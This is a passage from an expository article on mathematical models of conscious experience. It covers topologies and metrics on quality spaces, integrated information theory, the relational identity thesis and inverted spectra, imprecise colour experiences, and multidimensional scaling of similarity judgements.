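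In the preprint, Kleiner and Ludwig also consider a distance that counts steps in the similarity order instead of using real numbers. The distance between two colours is the length of the shortest path from one to the other along the order, or infinite if there is no path. They state that this satisfies the axioms for a metric, but it violates the triangle inequality if colours can tie. Suppose pink and orange are equally like crimson, and green is less like crimson than either. Pink and orange are then infinitely far apart, although each is one step from green and the path through green therefore has length 2.

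Counting the steps is also a problem, because transitivity allows a direct step between any two colours that the order ranks. The shortest path between them therefore always has length 1, unless each step must go to an immediate neighbour. But if there is always another colour between any two, no colour has immediate neighbours. Even if the steps could be counted, how similar pink and orange each are to crimson would not show how similar they are to each other.

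### Unity and the visual field

Kleiner and Ludwig do find a topology in experience, and it comes from the unity of experience. According to Bayne and Chalmers's thesis, a subject who has several conscious states at once also has a state that includes them all. Kleiner and Ludwig infer that if someone experiences a set X of aspects as belonging together, this togetherness is a further aspect, the *unity aspect* of X. They argue that the unity aspect disappears if a variation removes a member of X or takes one outside X, and otherwise remains. The unity aspect therefore matches X, and any collection of such sets passes the test.

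The thesis leads to a regress if it applies to every set. X and its unity aspect together form a larger set, which needs another unity aspect, and so on without end. Kleiner and Ludwig therefore restrict the thesis to sets that the subject experiences as unified, and they think introspection reveals only some of these at a time. They do not say in general which sets these are, but they work out one case, the *regions* of the visual field, which are sets of positions that visible objects occupy.

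Kleiner and Ludwig use the regions as the *closed* sets of a topology, which are the complements of its open sets. The whole field is a region, and we can count the empty set as one. The intersection of any number of regions, and the union of any two, must also be regions. They find this plausible, but the rule for intersections is hard to satisfy. If two regions share only an edge, their intersection is a line with no width, and it is doubtful that anyone sees an object with no width.

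The restriction that stops the regress also weakens the proof. Nine dots in a square grid can look like three rows or three columns. When the grouping switches from rows to columns, the variation preserves the set of positions in the top row, since they are all still there, but it changes the set's unity aspect, because the viewer no longer experiences the row as a unit.

A defender could reply that the dots are unified in Bayne and Chalmers's sense however the viewer groups them, because the viewer sees them all at once. But then any set of positions is unified, even a random scatter of spots. Every set of positions is then closed, so every set is also open and the topology is discrete. The regress gives no reason to exclude the scattered sets, because they contain only positions and no unity aspects. To get anything like the usual topology of a surface, Kleiner and Ludwig need a kind of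 unity that all regions and no scattered sets have.

Their test also does not select a single topology. It requires an aspect for each set in the collection, so if a collection passes, any smaller collection that obeys the rules passes too. If all regions pass, so do the five sets that Lee-Youngzie and colleagues used, which cannot separate two spots far to the left. If the discrete topology passed, every other topology on the same positions would too, and the problem of incompatible structures would return.

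Kleiner and Ludwig argue that two incompatible structures cannot correspond to exactly the same aspects. Even if that is true, both structures can pass their test. They also assume that if two structures are incompatible, some *automorphism* of one (a rearrangement of its points that preserves the structure) is not an automorphism of the other. This is false, because any rearrangement that preserves an order also preserves the reverse order. Topologies are another counterexample, because Kleiner and Ludwig treat each set in a topology as a separate relation. An automorphism must then preserve each set individually, so on a line the usual topology and the discrete one have the same single automorphism, which leaves every point in place. A simple repair is to require that the topology contain every set that has a matching aspect. Whether those sets satisfy the rules for a topology is then a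 factual question.

Even if the argument from unity works, it gives a topology on the space of apparent places, because its points are positions. The closeness of two places does not make any two qualities, or any two total experiences, similar.

### Other choices of points

Several other models of experience have neighbourhoods or distances, but they differ over what the points are. In Resende's model, the points are qualia. *Consciousness and topologically structured phenomenal spaces* (Prentner, 2019) starts from phenomenal objects, the things that appear within an experience. Posina and Roy use category theory in place of open sets. In *Qualia: The Geometry of Integrated Information* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2009), the points are probability distributions over the states of a physical system, and an experience is a shape made from many of them.

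| Model | Points | In the role of open sets | What nearness means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiner and Ludwig | positions in the visual field | complements of regions | being close together in the visual field |
| Resende | qualia | concepts | falling under the same concepts |
| Prentner | phenomenal objects | neighbourhoods based on overlap | touching or overlapping in a scene |
| Posina and Roy | points of a "cohesive" object, such as a graph | connected pieces | belonging to the same piece |
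| Balduzzi and Tononi | probability distributions | arrows with lengths in bits | a small difference in information |

In Resende's model, one quale is more specific than another if every concept that applies to the first also applies to the second. He assumes that any two qualia have a *disjunction*, the most specific quale that is less specific than both. Suppose a flashlight randomly produces red or blue light. After a few presses, someone realizes that the next flash will be one or the other, and this realization has its own quality, "either red or blue". As the disjunction of the two, it falls under every concept that applies to either flash.

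"Either red or blue" therefore lies in every neighbourhood of the red flash and of the blue one, so every neighbourhood of one quale overlaps every neighbourhood of any other. No metric can produce this topology, because in a metric space small enough balls around two different points never overlap. Nearness is also asymmetric. The red flash is not in every neighbourhood of the disjunction, since otherwise the two would fall under exactly the same concepts and be one quale.

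Resende also requires the space to be *sober*. Roughly, if someone answers yes or no for every concept, and the answers obey the logic of "and" and "or", then exactly one quale must fit them. For example, there might be infinitely many colours, and the concepts might be the empty set and every set that contains all but finitely many colours. Answering yes to every non-empty concept is then consistent, but no colour falls under all of them, so the model needs another quale that does. Resende thinks a logic that implied a quale nobody could find would be irrational. But a consistent description is not evidence that anyone could have the experience, and the same doubt applies to the limits that *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* adds to complete its space.

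For an observer whose experience follows classical physics and classical computing, Resende derives that qualia correspond to the open sets of a second space instead of the usual points. When Alice looks at a wall, each photon carries information about a region of it, which may be very small but is never an exact point. Her visual qualia therefore correspond to regions, and the points of the wall belong to her mental model of it. Resende thus derives positions from regions, whereas Kleiner and Ludwig start with positions and group them into regions.

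Prentner also wants to make the unity of consciousness precise. He treats phenomenal objects as divisions of a phenomenal space, so the whole and its parts shape each other. Kleiner and Ludwig describe his basic relation as overlap between mental objects. If "overlapping" replaces "similar" in the pretopology built from links, two objects are linked when a third object overlaps both and every part of that third object overlaps at least one of the two.

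Suppose a cup stands on a table, the table stands on a floor, and every object is in one piece. A patch that straddles the place where the cup and table meet links them. Nothing links the cup to the floor, because any object that reached both would have a part in the table that overlaps neither. Taking the closure of the cup therefore adds the table, and taking the closure again adds the floor. Neighbours in this structure are things that touch, so a white cup is nearer to the brown table beneath it than to an identical white cup across the room.

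Posina and Roy's model uses *cohesive* objects, which have points and connected pieces. Their main example is a graph, in which arrows join dots. A quality converts each cohesive object into one in which every piece has exactly one point.

Twelve hues can be represented as a ring of points with arrows only between neighbours. The ring is a single piece, so an extensive quality, which preserves the number of pieces, reduces it to one piece with one point. An intensive quality keeps all twelve points, but each must be in its own piece. Neither result shows which hues are neighbours. For combinations such as coloured shapes, the proposal is to use a product of qualities. The first step was to calculate the product of two triangles, which has nine vertices, 27 edges and 37 triangles, without yet interpreting these as qualities.

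### An experience as a shape

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory explains the quantity and quality of an experience by the information a physical system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. In the 2009 version, Balduzzi and Tononi assign a system of n on-off elements a space called Q, with 2ⁿ axes, one for each state of the system. A point in Q gives each state a probability of having been the system's previous state.

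Their simplest example has a sensor and a detector that turns on if and only if the sensor was on. Without knowledge of the mechanism, all four possible previous states of the pair have probability ¼. Given that the detector is now on, the sensor must have been on, so two of the states have probability ½ and the others 0. The length of the arrow from the first distribution to the second is the *relative entropy*, Σ p log₂(p/q), where p is a state's new probability and q its old one. Here the length is ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In the opposite direction it is infinite, because for two of the states ¼ is divided by 0, so arrow length is not a metric, which would have to be the same in both directions.

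Each subset of the system's connections specifies a distribution, which is a point in Q. The quale is the shape formed by all these points and the arrows between them. For one system of four elements, Q has 16 axes and a single quale has 399 points. Two nearby points in Q may therefore belong to the same experience, and their nearness means only that two sets of connections constrain the system's possible past states in similar ways.

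Balduzzi and Tononi propose that similarity between experiences reduces to similarity between shapes. In one of their examples, a system has two detectors with identical inputs, and both respond to red, white and rosé wine, so all three wines produce the same shape. Learning removes three connections, so the detectors no longer have identical inputs and each wine produces a different shape. When both detectors fire, the shape now corresponds to rosé alone and is more complex than the old shape for wine. To describe this change as movement in a qualia space, one needs a second space with one point for each whole shape, where the single point for wine would become three.

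Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, construct a space of this kind for a later version of the theory, IIT 3.0. The complete shape becomes one element of an experience space, which has an intensity, a scaling operation and a distance. The distance need not be a metric. In the building block of this space, an element consists of a point x in a metric space and an intensity r, and the distance from (x, r) to (y, s) is r · d(x, y). If x and y are 1 apart and have intensities 2 and 3, the distance is 2 from (x, 2) to (y, 3) but 3 from (y, 3) to (x, 2).

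The usual recipe for turning distances into open sets then gives the trivial topology, in which the only open sets are the empty set and the whole space. An open set that contains (x, r) must also contain (x, 0), because the distance to it is r · d(x, x) = 0. It must then contain every other element, because the distance from (x, 0) to (y, s) is 0 · d(x, y) = 0. Combining several building blocks gives the same result, because Kleiner and Tull add up their distances, and a sum of zeros is zero. If we exclude zero intensity from a building block and measure outwards from each element, open sets can separate different values of x, but they still cannot separate a faint experience from a strong one with the same x. The theory uses this distance to calculate how integrated a system is, and it works for that purpose without measuring how alike two experiences feel.

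Recent work on the theory separates the two questions more sharply. In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) hold that the quality of an experience is its own internal structure, and they aim to characterize that structure without comparing the experience with others. This is easiest for experiences of space, time and objects, whose parts we can at least partly distinguish by introspection. It is much harder for colours, where they welcome similarity ratings as indirect evidence. They suggest that the theory could explain why the internal structures of two qualities give rise to the similarity between them.

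## Whether a quality is fixed by its place among others

Hendren and colleagues explain the similarity of two qualities by the structure inside each of them. Some philosophers reverse this explanation. On their view, a quality is orange because it lies between red and yellow, and orange has no inner nature that explains that position. If they are right, an experience's similarities to others partly make it what it is, so a map of similarities also describes part of what makes each quality the one it is.

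### Clark's qualitative niche

Clark builds a quality space from three kinds of judgement: whether two stimuli match, whether a subject can tell them apart over repeated trials, and which of two is more like a third. When one stimulus matches two others that don't match each other, like the middle one of Poincaré's weights, its quality must lie between theirs. Many such results order the hues, with orange between red and yellow.

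Although the judgements compare stimuli, Clark argues that no stimulus can appear in the definition of a quality. If people with normal colour vision look for a green chip that is neither yellowish nor bluish, each person picks the same chip every time, but different people pick different chips. No single stimulus therefore looks pure green to everyone. But people do share the pattern of relations among the colours, in which orange always lies between red and yellow.

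Clark therefore defines orange by its position, roughly as a reddish yellow that is equally similar to red and yellow and more similar to either than to turquoise. Red, yellow and turquoise need definitions of the same kind, so he defines all the colours at once. The method is to list every similarity among them and then replace each colour word with a variable. The result, called a *Ramsey sentence*, states only that there are qualities related in these ways, and orange is whatever occupies one particular position. Clark calls such a position a *qualitative niche*. He does not define the niche by causes and effects, because turquoise could have signalled anything that orange does.

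Paul Boghossian and David Velleman raised a difficulty for views of this kind. Someone who sees a shade of red does not thereby see that yellower and bluer shades exist. If the viewer does not see the colour as having a position, nothing in the experience seems to justify giving it one. Clark replies that a colour can have a position without appearing to have it. The viewer can distinguish a red patch from others by hue, saturation and brightness, and the patch's position merely records its value on each dimension.

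Clark's evidence that qualities are relational comes from research on vision. In 1948 Hans Wallach projected a disc of light onto a screen and surrounded it with a ring from a second projector. The brighter he made the ring, the darker the disc looked, although the light on the disc stayed the same. When observers adjusted one such disc to match another, the two could look the same grey even if one reflected up to ten times as much light, as long as the ratio of disc to ring brightness was the same for both. Similarly, a television screen looks grey when it is off, but a hat shown on the same screen can look black because the set adds light around it.

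These observations show that the look of a disc depends on the light around it at that moment, but not that grey consists in its similarities to other qualities, most of which are absent from the scene. A quality can depend on something without being a relation to it, as a crust's crispness depends on the heat of the oven.

Clark also argues that if orange were an intrinsic quality, its resemblance to red and yellow would be an accident, and the same orange could have looked most like blue. He finds this inconceivable, and most people would probably agree. But intrinsic properties can also make similarities necessary. A three-metre pole must be closer in length to a four-metre pole than to a nine-metre one, although neither of those determines its length. If each colour has an internal structure, as Hendren and colleagues hold, those structures could determine the similarities between colours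 in the same way. The necessity of the resemblance is therefore no reason to prefer Clark's explanation to theirs.

### Qualities outside awareness

Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, relies on discrimination alone. He starts from *just noticeable differences*, the smallest differences between stimuli that a subject can detect. These can be used to build a space of all the stimuli that someone can tell apart. To tell two stimuli apart, a perceiver must be in two different states, and Rosenthal defines mental qualities as the properties of those states that make the discrimination possible. Each quality is fixed by its relative location in the space.

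If a quality is identified by its distances from other qualities, it matters whether those distances are measured by discrimination or by judged similarity. Bujack and colleagues found diminishing returns, so counting the just noticeable steps between two greys may give a different distance from asking people how different the greys look. Anyone who holds a theory like Rosenthal's or Clark's has to specify which distances count, but the claim that similar experiences lie close together requires only that the two measures agree on which greys are near each other.

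Rosenthal also argues that mental qualities can occur without consciousness, because people can discriminate stimuli they are not aware of perceiving. When a second image masks a colour, people who report not seeing the colour can still guess it with more than 80% accuracy. Liam Norman and colleagues found in 2014 that a masked stimulus primed people's responses to the mask if the two matched in surface colour, but not if they matched in spectral reflectance, the proportion of light reflected at each wavelength. Rosenthal infers that the unconscious state and the conscious one shared a colour quality.

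Rosenthal finds further support in an experiment by Diana Raffman. Her subjects compared neighbouring patches that were sometimes identical and sometimes differed by less than a conscious just noticeable difference. Whenever they judged two patches the same, they adjusted a disc to match them. Over the series, their settings roughly followed the rising wavelengths, even where they had reported no difference between neighbours. Rosenthal concludes that their colour experiences had an unconscious aspect. But the result fits Fara's view equally well, since the patches may have looked different without the subjects noticing.

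If a quale is a felt quality, Rosenthal's unconscious qualities cannot be points in a space of experiences. A space built from everything a person can discriminate may contain positions that none of their experiences occupy. Rosenthal also allows that awareness can misrepresent a quality. John Grimes switched pictures while viewers' eyes were moving, and 18% of the viewers missed a conspicuous change from green to red in the centre. In Rosenthal's view, these viewers had a red quality but remained aware of themselves as seeing green. If he is right, two states can be close in quality and far apart in how they seem to the subject, so anyone claiming that similar experiences lie close together has to specify which kind of similarity they mean.

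### Resemblance and identity

All sides agree that orange is more like red than blue is. A colour map needs only facts of this kind, and so does the claim that similar experiences lie close together. The *relational identity thesis* is the much stronger claim that a quality's similarity relations to other qualities make it the quality it is. A quality would therefore be orange if and only if it had all of orange's relations. Neurophenomenal structuralism combines this thesis with the claim that neural activity mirrors the structure of the qualities.

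The philosopher Joseph Levine imagined someone whose visual experience contains only one hue, the one other people experience when they see red. According to the relational identity thesis, this is impossible, because a hue cannot have red's place among other hues if there are no others. The thesis also implies that a person who saw only red and a person who saw only green would experience the same quality, since each would have a space with a single hue.

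Clark accepts that we can imagine Levine's case but denies that it could happen. According to the opponent-process theory, the visual system registers red and green as opposite directions on a single axis. Clark infers that a person who could not see green could not see red either. This may be true of humans, but it shows only that the two abilities depend on the same mechanism. Levine's case would still be a problem for the thesis if some other visual system could produce the experience of red without that mechanism.

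Another difficulty is that no two people have exactly the same colour space. If sharing a quality required it to have exactly the same relations to other qualities, perhaps no two people would ever share one. Clark compares colours to noses. We can identify the nose on different faces, even though no two faces have quite the same shape, because it has a corresponding place in each. But in a long line of people whose colour spaces each differ slightly from the next person's, each person's orange could correspond well to the next person's, while the last person's space contained nothing much like the first person's orange. Rough correspondence is therefore not transitive, whereas being the same quality is.

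Fleming and Shea (2024) take a middle position, in which relations make up part of an experience's character. This avoids Levine's problem if the rest can distinguish a lone red from a lone green. The claim that similar experiences lie close together avoids both problems, because it implies nothing about what the one hue in Levine's case is, and it can be true within each person's colour space even if no two people share a quality.

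### Reflecting the hue circle

The best-known test of the relational identity thesis is the *inverted spectrum*, which goes back to John Locke. In it, two people use colour words in the same way and make the same comparisons, but one experiences green where the other experiences red. If this is possible, no one can tell from their comparisons which qualities they experience.

Such an inversion can go unnoticed only if the quality space has a *symmetry*, which is a one-to-one mapping f of the space onto itself that preserves every similarity. If a metric d represents similarity, this means that d(f(a), f(b)) = d(a, b) for all qualities a and b. Mapping every quality to itself always satisfies this condition, so an inversion requires some other symmetry.

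Suppose that hues form a circle, with red at 0°, yellow at 90°, green at 180° and blue at 270°, and that the distance between two hues is the shorter angle between them. Reflect the circle across the line from red to green, so that the hue at angle θ moves to −θ, which is the same position as 360° − θ. Red and green stay where they are, yellow swaps with blue, and orange, at 45°, swaps with purple, at 315°. The difference between two angles θ and φ becomes (−θ) − (−φ) = −(θ − φ), which has the same size, so the reflection preserves every distance. For example, orange and purple are both 45° from red and 135° from green.

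Clark imagines two observers, Otto and Sally. If Sally's hues are the reflection of Otto's, then when both look at a banana, she has the quality he has when he looks at a blue sky, but she learned to call it "yellow". They agree that a banana is closer in hue to an orange than a plum is, and they agree on every other comparison of hues.

The relational identity thesis implies that Otto and Sally do not differ at all. The circle can also be rotated by any angle without changing a distance, so once the colour words are removed, every hue has the same description. If the description determines the quality, all the hues are a single quality, which is absurd. Goodman's criterion for the identity of qualia distinguishes orange from purple because they match different hues, but it presupposes that those hues are distinct. On the plain circle, once two hues that are not opposite each other are identified,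 such as red and yellow, every other hue is fixed by its distances from them, but the pattern of distances cannot identify the first two.

Clark thinks inversion is conceivable and describes it as a case in which new stimuli present the same old qualities. He cannot describe it that way if the qualities form a plain circle, because the pattern does not determine whether Sally's quality when she looks at the banana is yellow or blue. He thinks the only inversion that would threaten his view is one in which orange itself came to resemble blue more than it resembles yellow. But a plain circle also threatens his view, even if no quality changes its neighbours.

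Rosenthal argues that a quality space cannot have an axis of symmetry, because a creature with such a space could not distinguish stimuli on one side of the axis from those on the other. But the plain circle has axes of symmetry, and a creature with this space could easily tell yellow from blue, which are 180° apart on it. A symmetry preserves the distance between two qualities rather than reducing it to zero. Rosenthal's conclusion follows only if qualities with the same relations must be identical, an assumption that the inverted spectrum calls into question.

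None of this affects the claim that similar experiences lie close together. The reflection maps the ball of any radius around a hue to the ball of the same radius around its mirror image, so it preserves neighbourhoods as well as distances. Similar hues therefore lie close together for Sally just as they do for Otto.

### Which inversions real colours allow

Real colours do not form a plain circle. In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer examined their symmetries to determine which inversions would escape detection. Reversing the rainbow, the literal version of Locke's idea, would be detectable because it would exchange orange with blue. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, whereas some blues do not look like a mixture at all. Sally would say that the sky looks like a blend of two hues, and Otto would disagree.

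The same problem affects some inversions that look simple in a numerical code for colours. *inverting qualia with group theory* represents each colour by three numbers, for its red, green and blue channels, and considers the six ways of rearranging the channels. Exchanging red and blue is a symmetry of this code but not of how the colours look. It turns yellow, which has full red and green, into cyan, which has full green and blue. Cyan looks both greenish and bluish, but a pure yellow does not look like a mixture of two other hues.

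Palmer's analysis leaves three candidates. Consider the three opposed pairs red and green, yellow and blue, and white and black. Reversing some of these pairs and leaving the others alone gives eight combinations, including the one that changes nothing. However, the strongest yellows are light and the strongest blues are dark. If only yellow and blue were reversed, Sally would judge a strong yellow to be less like white than a strong blue, and Otto would judge the opposite. Reversing white and black alone would also be noticeable, because the strongest yellow would now be dark. These two pairs therefore have to be reversed together or not at all, which leaves

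- red with green;
- yellow with blue, together with white with black;
- all three pairs.

Clark's examples also rule out swapping the red–green axis with the yellow–blue axis. As the light increases at dawn, reds and greens become visible before yellows and blues, so with the axes swapped, Sally would see the hues appear in the wrong order. This does not rule out swapping red with green, because both belong to the axis that becomes active first.

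Palmer's three candidate inversions might be noticed if colour categories are part of experience. Exchanging red with green turns orange into a yellowish green. English has a basic word for orange but none for yellowish green. If orange looks like a distinct kind of colour, and this is not just an effect of the language, Sally would find the category in the wrong place. The symmetries are also only approximate, so careful enough comparisons might reveal all three inversions. Rosenthal states that no known sense has a quality space with an axis of symmetry.

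Even so, asymmetries in human colour space may not save the relational identity thesis. *Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism*, a reply to Palmer, makes a similar point in its title about functionalism, the view that causal roles define mental states. If a theory is about every possible mind, one possible creature with a symmetrical hue circle is enough to challenge it. A defender can restrict the relational identity thesis to human colours, but then needs another account of what distinguishes that creature's hues.

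Others question what Palmer's symmetries would show. Ross (1999), in *An externalist approach to understanding color experience*, objects that Palmer assumes *phenomenal internalism*, the view that what an experience is like depends only on what is inside the subject. If it also depends on the colours of the things people see, Otto's and Sally's experiences need not differ just because their internal states do. Van Gulick (1999), in *Out of sight but not out of mind*, argues that colour experience also depends on relations outside colour space. If red seems warm and green seems cool, for instance, exchanging them could be noticeable even if it preserved every similarity between colours. Both replies make inversion harder, but they appeal to more than a colour's place among other colours, so they do not support the relational identity thesis in its pure form.

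*Isomorphisms and subjective colors* (Lockhead and Huettel, 1999) compared pigments with the illusory colours people see in flickering bars. The perceived relations between colours were as similar for the illusory colours as for the pigments, and Lockhead and Huettel took this as evidence that people with similar bodies have experiences with the same structure. But Otto and Sally's experiences also have the same structure. Concluding that their hues are the same too requires the further assumption that similar brains produce similar qualities. Lockhead and Huettel think the barrier to knowing other people's experiences extends to all knowledge and becomes less distinct as theories grow stronger.

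### Colours without an exact shade

An object that looks crimson when someone looks straight at it may look red at the edge of their vision without looking any particular shade of red. Lee (2021), in *Modeling Mental Qualities*, calls this a difference in *precision* and argues that the usual quality spaces cannot represent it. Each point in colour space has an exact hue, saturation and brightness, which the peripheral experience lacks. Adding a fourth dimension for precision would not solve the problem, because the experience would still need an exact value on the other three.

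Imprecision is different from random error. Lee imagines two perceivers who repeatedly see the same scarlet chip. Achilles experiences it as scarlet on one occasion and crimson on another, so his visual process is unreliable, although each experience is precise. Zagreus has exactly the same vaguely red experience every time, which makes his experience imprecise even though the process is reliable.

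Lee's solution is to represent each quality by a region of the space, with larger regions for less precise qualities. This raises the substantive question of which regions to allow. If every region must be connected, for example, no quality can represent something as either crimson or aquamarine but nothing in between. Resende's "either red or blue" would violate this rule, so the two models differ on which experiences are possible.

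Regions also need a new measure of distance. The average distance between their points is unsuitable, because an interval of length 2 would be at distance 2/3 from itself. Lee avoids this by treating the shared part of two regions differently from the rest. If A and B are regions, A∖B is the part of A outside B, μ gives the size of a region and avg the average distance between two regions, then his measure of qualitative similarity is

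qual(A, B) = [avg(A, B∖A) · μ(B∖A) + avg(B, A∖B) · μ(A∖B)] / μ(A ∪ B).

The distance between regions A and B is zero if they are the same region. If they do not overlap, it is the average distance between their points. For example, suppose a precise blue occupies the stretch from 0 to 2 on a line, a precise green the stretch from 10 to 12, and an imprecise green the stretch from 6 to 16. Both greens are at distance 10 from the blue, but the precise green is more like the blue in being precise. Lee therefore measures precision similarity separately, as the size of the smaller region divided by the size of the larger. The precise green scores 2/2 = 1 with the blue, and the imprecise green scores 2/10 = 0.2. Lee calls this ratio a pseudometric, but a pseudometric gives 0 between a thing and itself, and the ratio gives 1. Taking the absolute value of its logarithm turns it into a distance.

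Lee doubts that there is an objective way to combine the two measures, which affects both the claim about closeness and the relational identity thesis. Suppose a shade comes into focus through a series of experiences, each with a region half as wide as the one before and with the same centre. If the first region extends 1 unit on either side of the centre, the first and second experiences are 0.375 apart by the qualitative measure, the second and third are 0.1875 apart, and so on towards zero. But each experience differs in precision from the one before by the same factor of two. So whether successive experiences become ever more alike depends on whether we compare them by quality or by precision. The series also narrows to a single point, and Lee allows that points may be idealizations that correspond to no actual quality.

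Regions offer another explanation of Poincaré's weights. Lee calls two stimuli *strongly discriminable* if their regions do not overlap, and *weakly discriminable* if the regions overlap in part. A subject can be sure that strongly discriminable stimuli differ, but not that weakly discriminable ones do. The region for B can overlap those for both A and C even if A and C do not overlap each other, so failing to be strongly discriminable is not transitive. Lee suggests that the probability of judging A the same as B, B the same as C, but A different from C is roughly

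overlap(A, B) × overlap(B, C) × (1 − overlap(A, C)),

where overlap is the size of the shared part divided by the average size of the two regions. For three equal intervals, evenly spaced along a line, this is never more than 8/27, or about 30%. The maximum occurs when each interval shares two thirds of its length with the next. Poincaré described the pattern as a regular outcome, so the formula seems too low for his weights. Lee allows for this kind of failure, since other factors influence judgements and the formula may only indicate what makes the pattern more or less likely.

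The precision of experiences also weakens the inference from discriminable stimuli to mental qualities. Clark argues that the inner states behind someone's discriminations must have at least as much structure as the apparent colours, and that positing more would be unparsimonious. Lee thinks there is more, because experiences of colour, unlike the colours of objects, can be precise or imprecise. The relational identity thesis can accommodate this if relations of precision help fix a quality, but then similarity of hue, saturation and brightness is not enough to fix it.

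### Intensity and neighbourhoods

Similarity maps can also leave out how intense an experience is. Lee mentions in a note that many models assign higher values to higher magnitudes, so that a brighter colour has a higher value for brightness, but he concentrates on similarity. Distances alone do not determine which end of such a scale is the more intense. If loudness runs from 0 to 10, replacing every loudness t with 10 − t preserves all the distances but swaps the faintest sound with the loudest. Distances also do not determine where the scale starts. A listener whose loudnesses run from 5 to 15 has the same pattern of distances as one whose loudnesses run from 0 to 10, even though every tone sounds louder to the first.

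Stanley's cone solves the problem of direction, because experiences fade towards the origin, but it does not determine absolute intensity. Doubling every experience maps the cone one-to-one onto itself and preserves addition, scaling and all the open sets. It also doubles every distance in any norm, so the order of the distances stays the same. If one person's pains, sounds and colours were all twice as strong as another's, their qualities would therefore be the same under the relational identity thesis, at least if the structure of the cone supplied all the relations. A defender of the thesis could deny any difference between the two people, or could follow Van Gulick and include relations outside the space, such as how hard each person tries to avoid the pain.

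Without distances, the relational identity thesis has even fewer relations by which to identify a quality. Every homeomorphism of a space onto itself preserves its topology, and there are far more homeomorphisms than symmetries in the sense defined above. On a scale of loudness from 0 to 1, squaring every value is a homeomorphism that moves 0.5 to 0.25. Others can move any loudness strictly between 0 and 1 to any other such loudness. The topology therefore distinguishes the two ends of the scale from everything between them, but not one end from the other or a moderately soft tone from a moderately loud one. On a ring of hues, it does not distinguish any hue from any other. A topology can describe how experiences vary continuously, but something else has to make one of them red and another green.

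## Mapping experience from similarity judgements

Researchers make a similarity map by asking people about stimuli, such as coloured chips or tones, and using an algorithm to turn the answers into positions. The map therefore represents experiences only as well as the answers do. Paßler and Doerig call quality spaces "measurable proxies" for the structure of experience, and think researchers may have no more direct way to study it. They assume that people's answers systematically reflect their experiences under normal conditions, though not if, for example, someone coerces the participant.

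### From answers to a table

In a rating task, a participant sees two colours and gives a number for how alike they look. In an odd-one-out task, the participant sees three items and picks the one least like the others, which marks the other two as the most alike pair. In an arrangement task, the participant moves items around a screen until similar ones are close together. Fleming and Shea, in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, also mention indirect measures such as processing times, which are useful because similar items usually take longer to tell apart.

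The number of questions grows quickly with the number of items: 93 colours form 4,278 pairs (N(N − 1)/2 for N items) and 129,766 groups of three. Arranging all 93 colours on a screen gives every distance at once, but the screen is flat, so the arrangement has at most two dimensions, however many the experiences have. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Marieke Mur's "inverse" scaling reduces this problem by combining arrangements of many smaller sets.

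The answers go into a table with a row and a column for each item, where each cell gives the dissimilarity of two items. Experimenters often average the answers over many people and over both orders of presentation. Averaging the two orders makes the table symmetric, so it hides any asymmetry of the kind Tversky found.

### Eight hues on a line and in a plane

*Multidimensional scaling* gives each item a position so that the distances between positions fit the table as well as possible. Its measure of misfit is called *stress*. If δ is the dissimilarity of a pair in the table and d is its distance on the map, one common version is

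stress = √[Σ(δ − d)² / Σδ²],

where both sums run over all pairs. A perfect map has stress 0, and a map that puts every item at the same point has stress 1.

Suppose eight hues, numbered 0 to 7, are equally spaced around a ring, and the dissimilarity of two hues is the number of steps between them the shorter way round. The first row of the dissimilarity table is then 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, and each later row is the one above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front.

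The hues cannot be placed on a line so that their distances follow the order of these dissimilarities. Hues 0, 2, 4 and 6 are enough to show this, because among these four, opposite pairs are four steps apart and neighbouring pairs only two. The same pattern ruled out a straight line for red, yellow, green and blue.

The lowest stress possible on a line is 0.44, and two quite different maps achieve it, so stress is no basis for choosing between them. One map cuts the ring between hues 7 and 0 and lays the hues out in order, which puts two neighbours at opposite ends. The other flattens the ring into the order 0, 1, 7, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4, which puts the opposite hues 2 and 6 side by side.

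In a plane, the hues can form a regular octagon of radius 1.64, where hues one, two, three and four steps apart lie at distances of 1.26, 2.32, 3.03 and 3.28. The stress falls to 0.14, and all the distances are in the right order. In the early 1960s the psychologist Roger Shepard and the statistician Joseph Kruskal developed *non-metric* scaling, which fits only the order of the distances. By that standard the octagon fits perfectly, so two dimensions are enough.

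However, no Euclidean space, whatever its number of dimensions, reproduces the step distances exactly. Hue 2 is two steps from hue 0 and two from hue 4, which are four steps apart, so it must lie at the midpoint of the straight line between them. Hue 6 must lie there too, for the same reason, but it is four steps from hue 2. The step distances contain no error and satisfy every axiom of a metric, so the remaining stress comes from requiring straight-line distances.

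Extra dimensions never raise the lowest possible stress, so a good fit is not enough to justify them. Eight points in seven dimensions can all be equally far apart, and slight shifts can then put the distances in any order. Seven dimensions would therefore guarantee a perfect non-metric fit even if the participants had answered at random. Researchers usually stop adding dimensions when the stress stops falling by much, or choose the number that best predicts answers left out of the fitting. In *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, Kob (2023) gives two warnings about reducing brain data to a few dimensions that apply equally to similarity judgements. Researchers have some freedom in choosing the number of dimensions, and two spaces with the same number of dimensions need not represent the same features.

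An extra dimension may also come from how people judge large differences. Suppose three greys are equally spaced in lightness, but people's judgements follow the square root of the difference. The dissimilarities are then 1, 1 and 1.41, the sides of a right-angled triangle. A metric map needs two dimensions to fit them exactly, although the greys differ only in lightness. Non-metric scaling avoids this because it only has to match the order of the dissimilarities, which a line already does. The diminishing returns that Bujack and colleagues found are therefore a reason to distrust dimensions that only a metric map requires.

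### The colour ring and the colour solid

Isaac Newton arranged the hues in a circle in 1704. Similarity judgements later led to nearly the same shape without assuming it. In 1954 the Swedish psychologist Gösta Ekman had 31 people rate the similarity of every pair of 14 colours, with wavelengths from 434 to 674 nanometres. Using factor analysis, which explains correlations through a few underlying variables, he found five factors. When Shepard applied his scaling method to the same ratings in 1962, he needed only two dimensions, and the colours lay along a ring with a gap.

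The gap was between violet and red, the two ends of the spectrum. As Kob explains, purple connects these ends because it looks similar to both blue and red. But no single wavelength looks purple, and Ekman's set contained no mixtures. His colours therefore lay on a curve with the topology of a line segment, and closing it into a ring would have required purples. Which colours are sampled can thus determine whether a map is a line or a ring.

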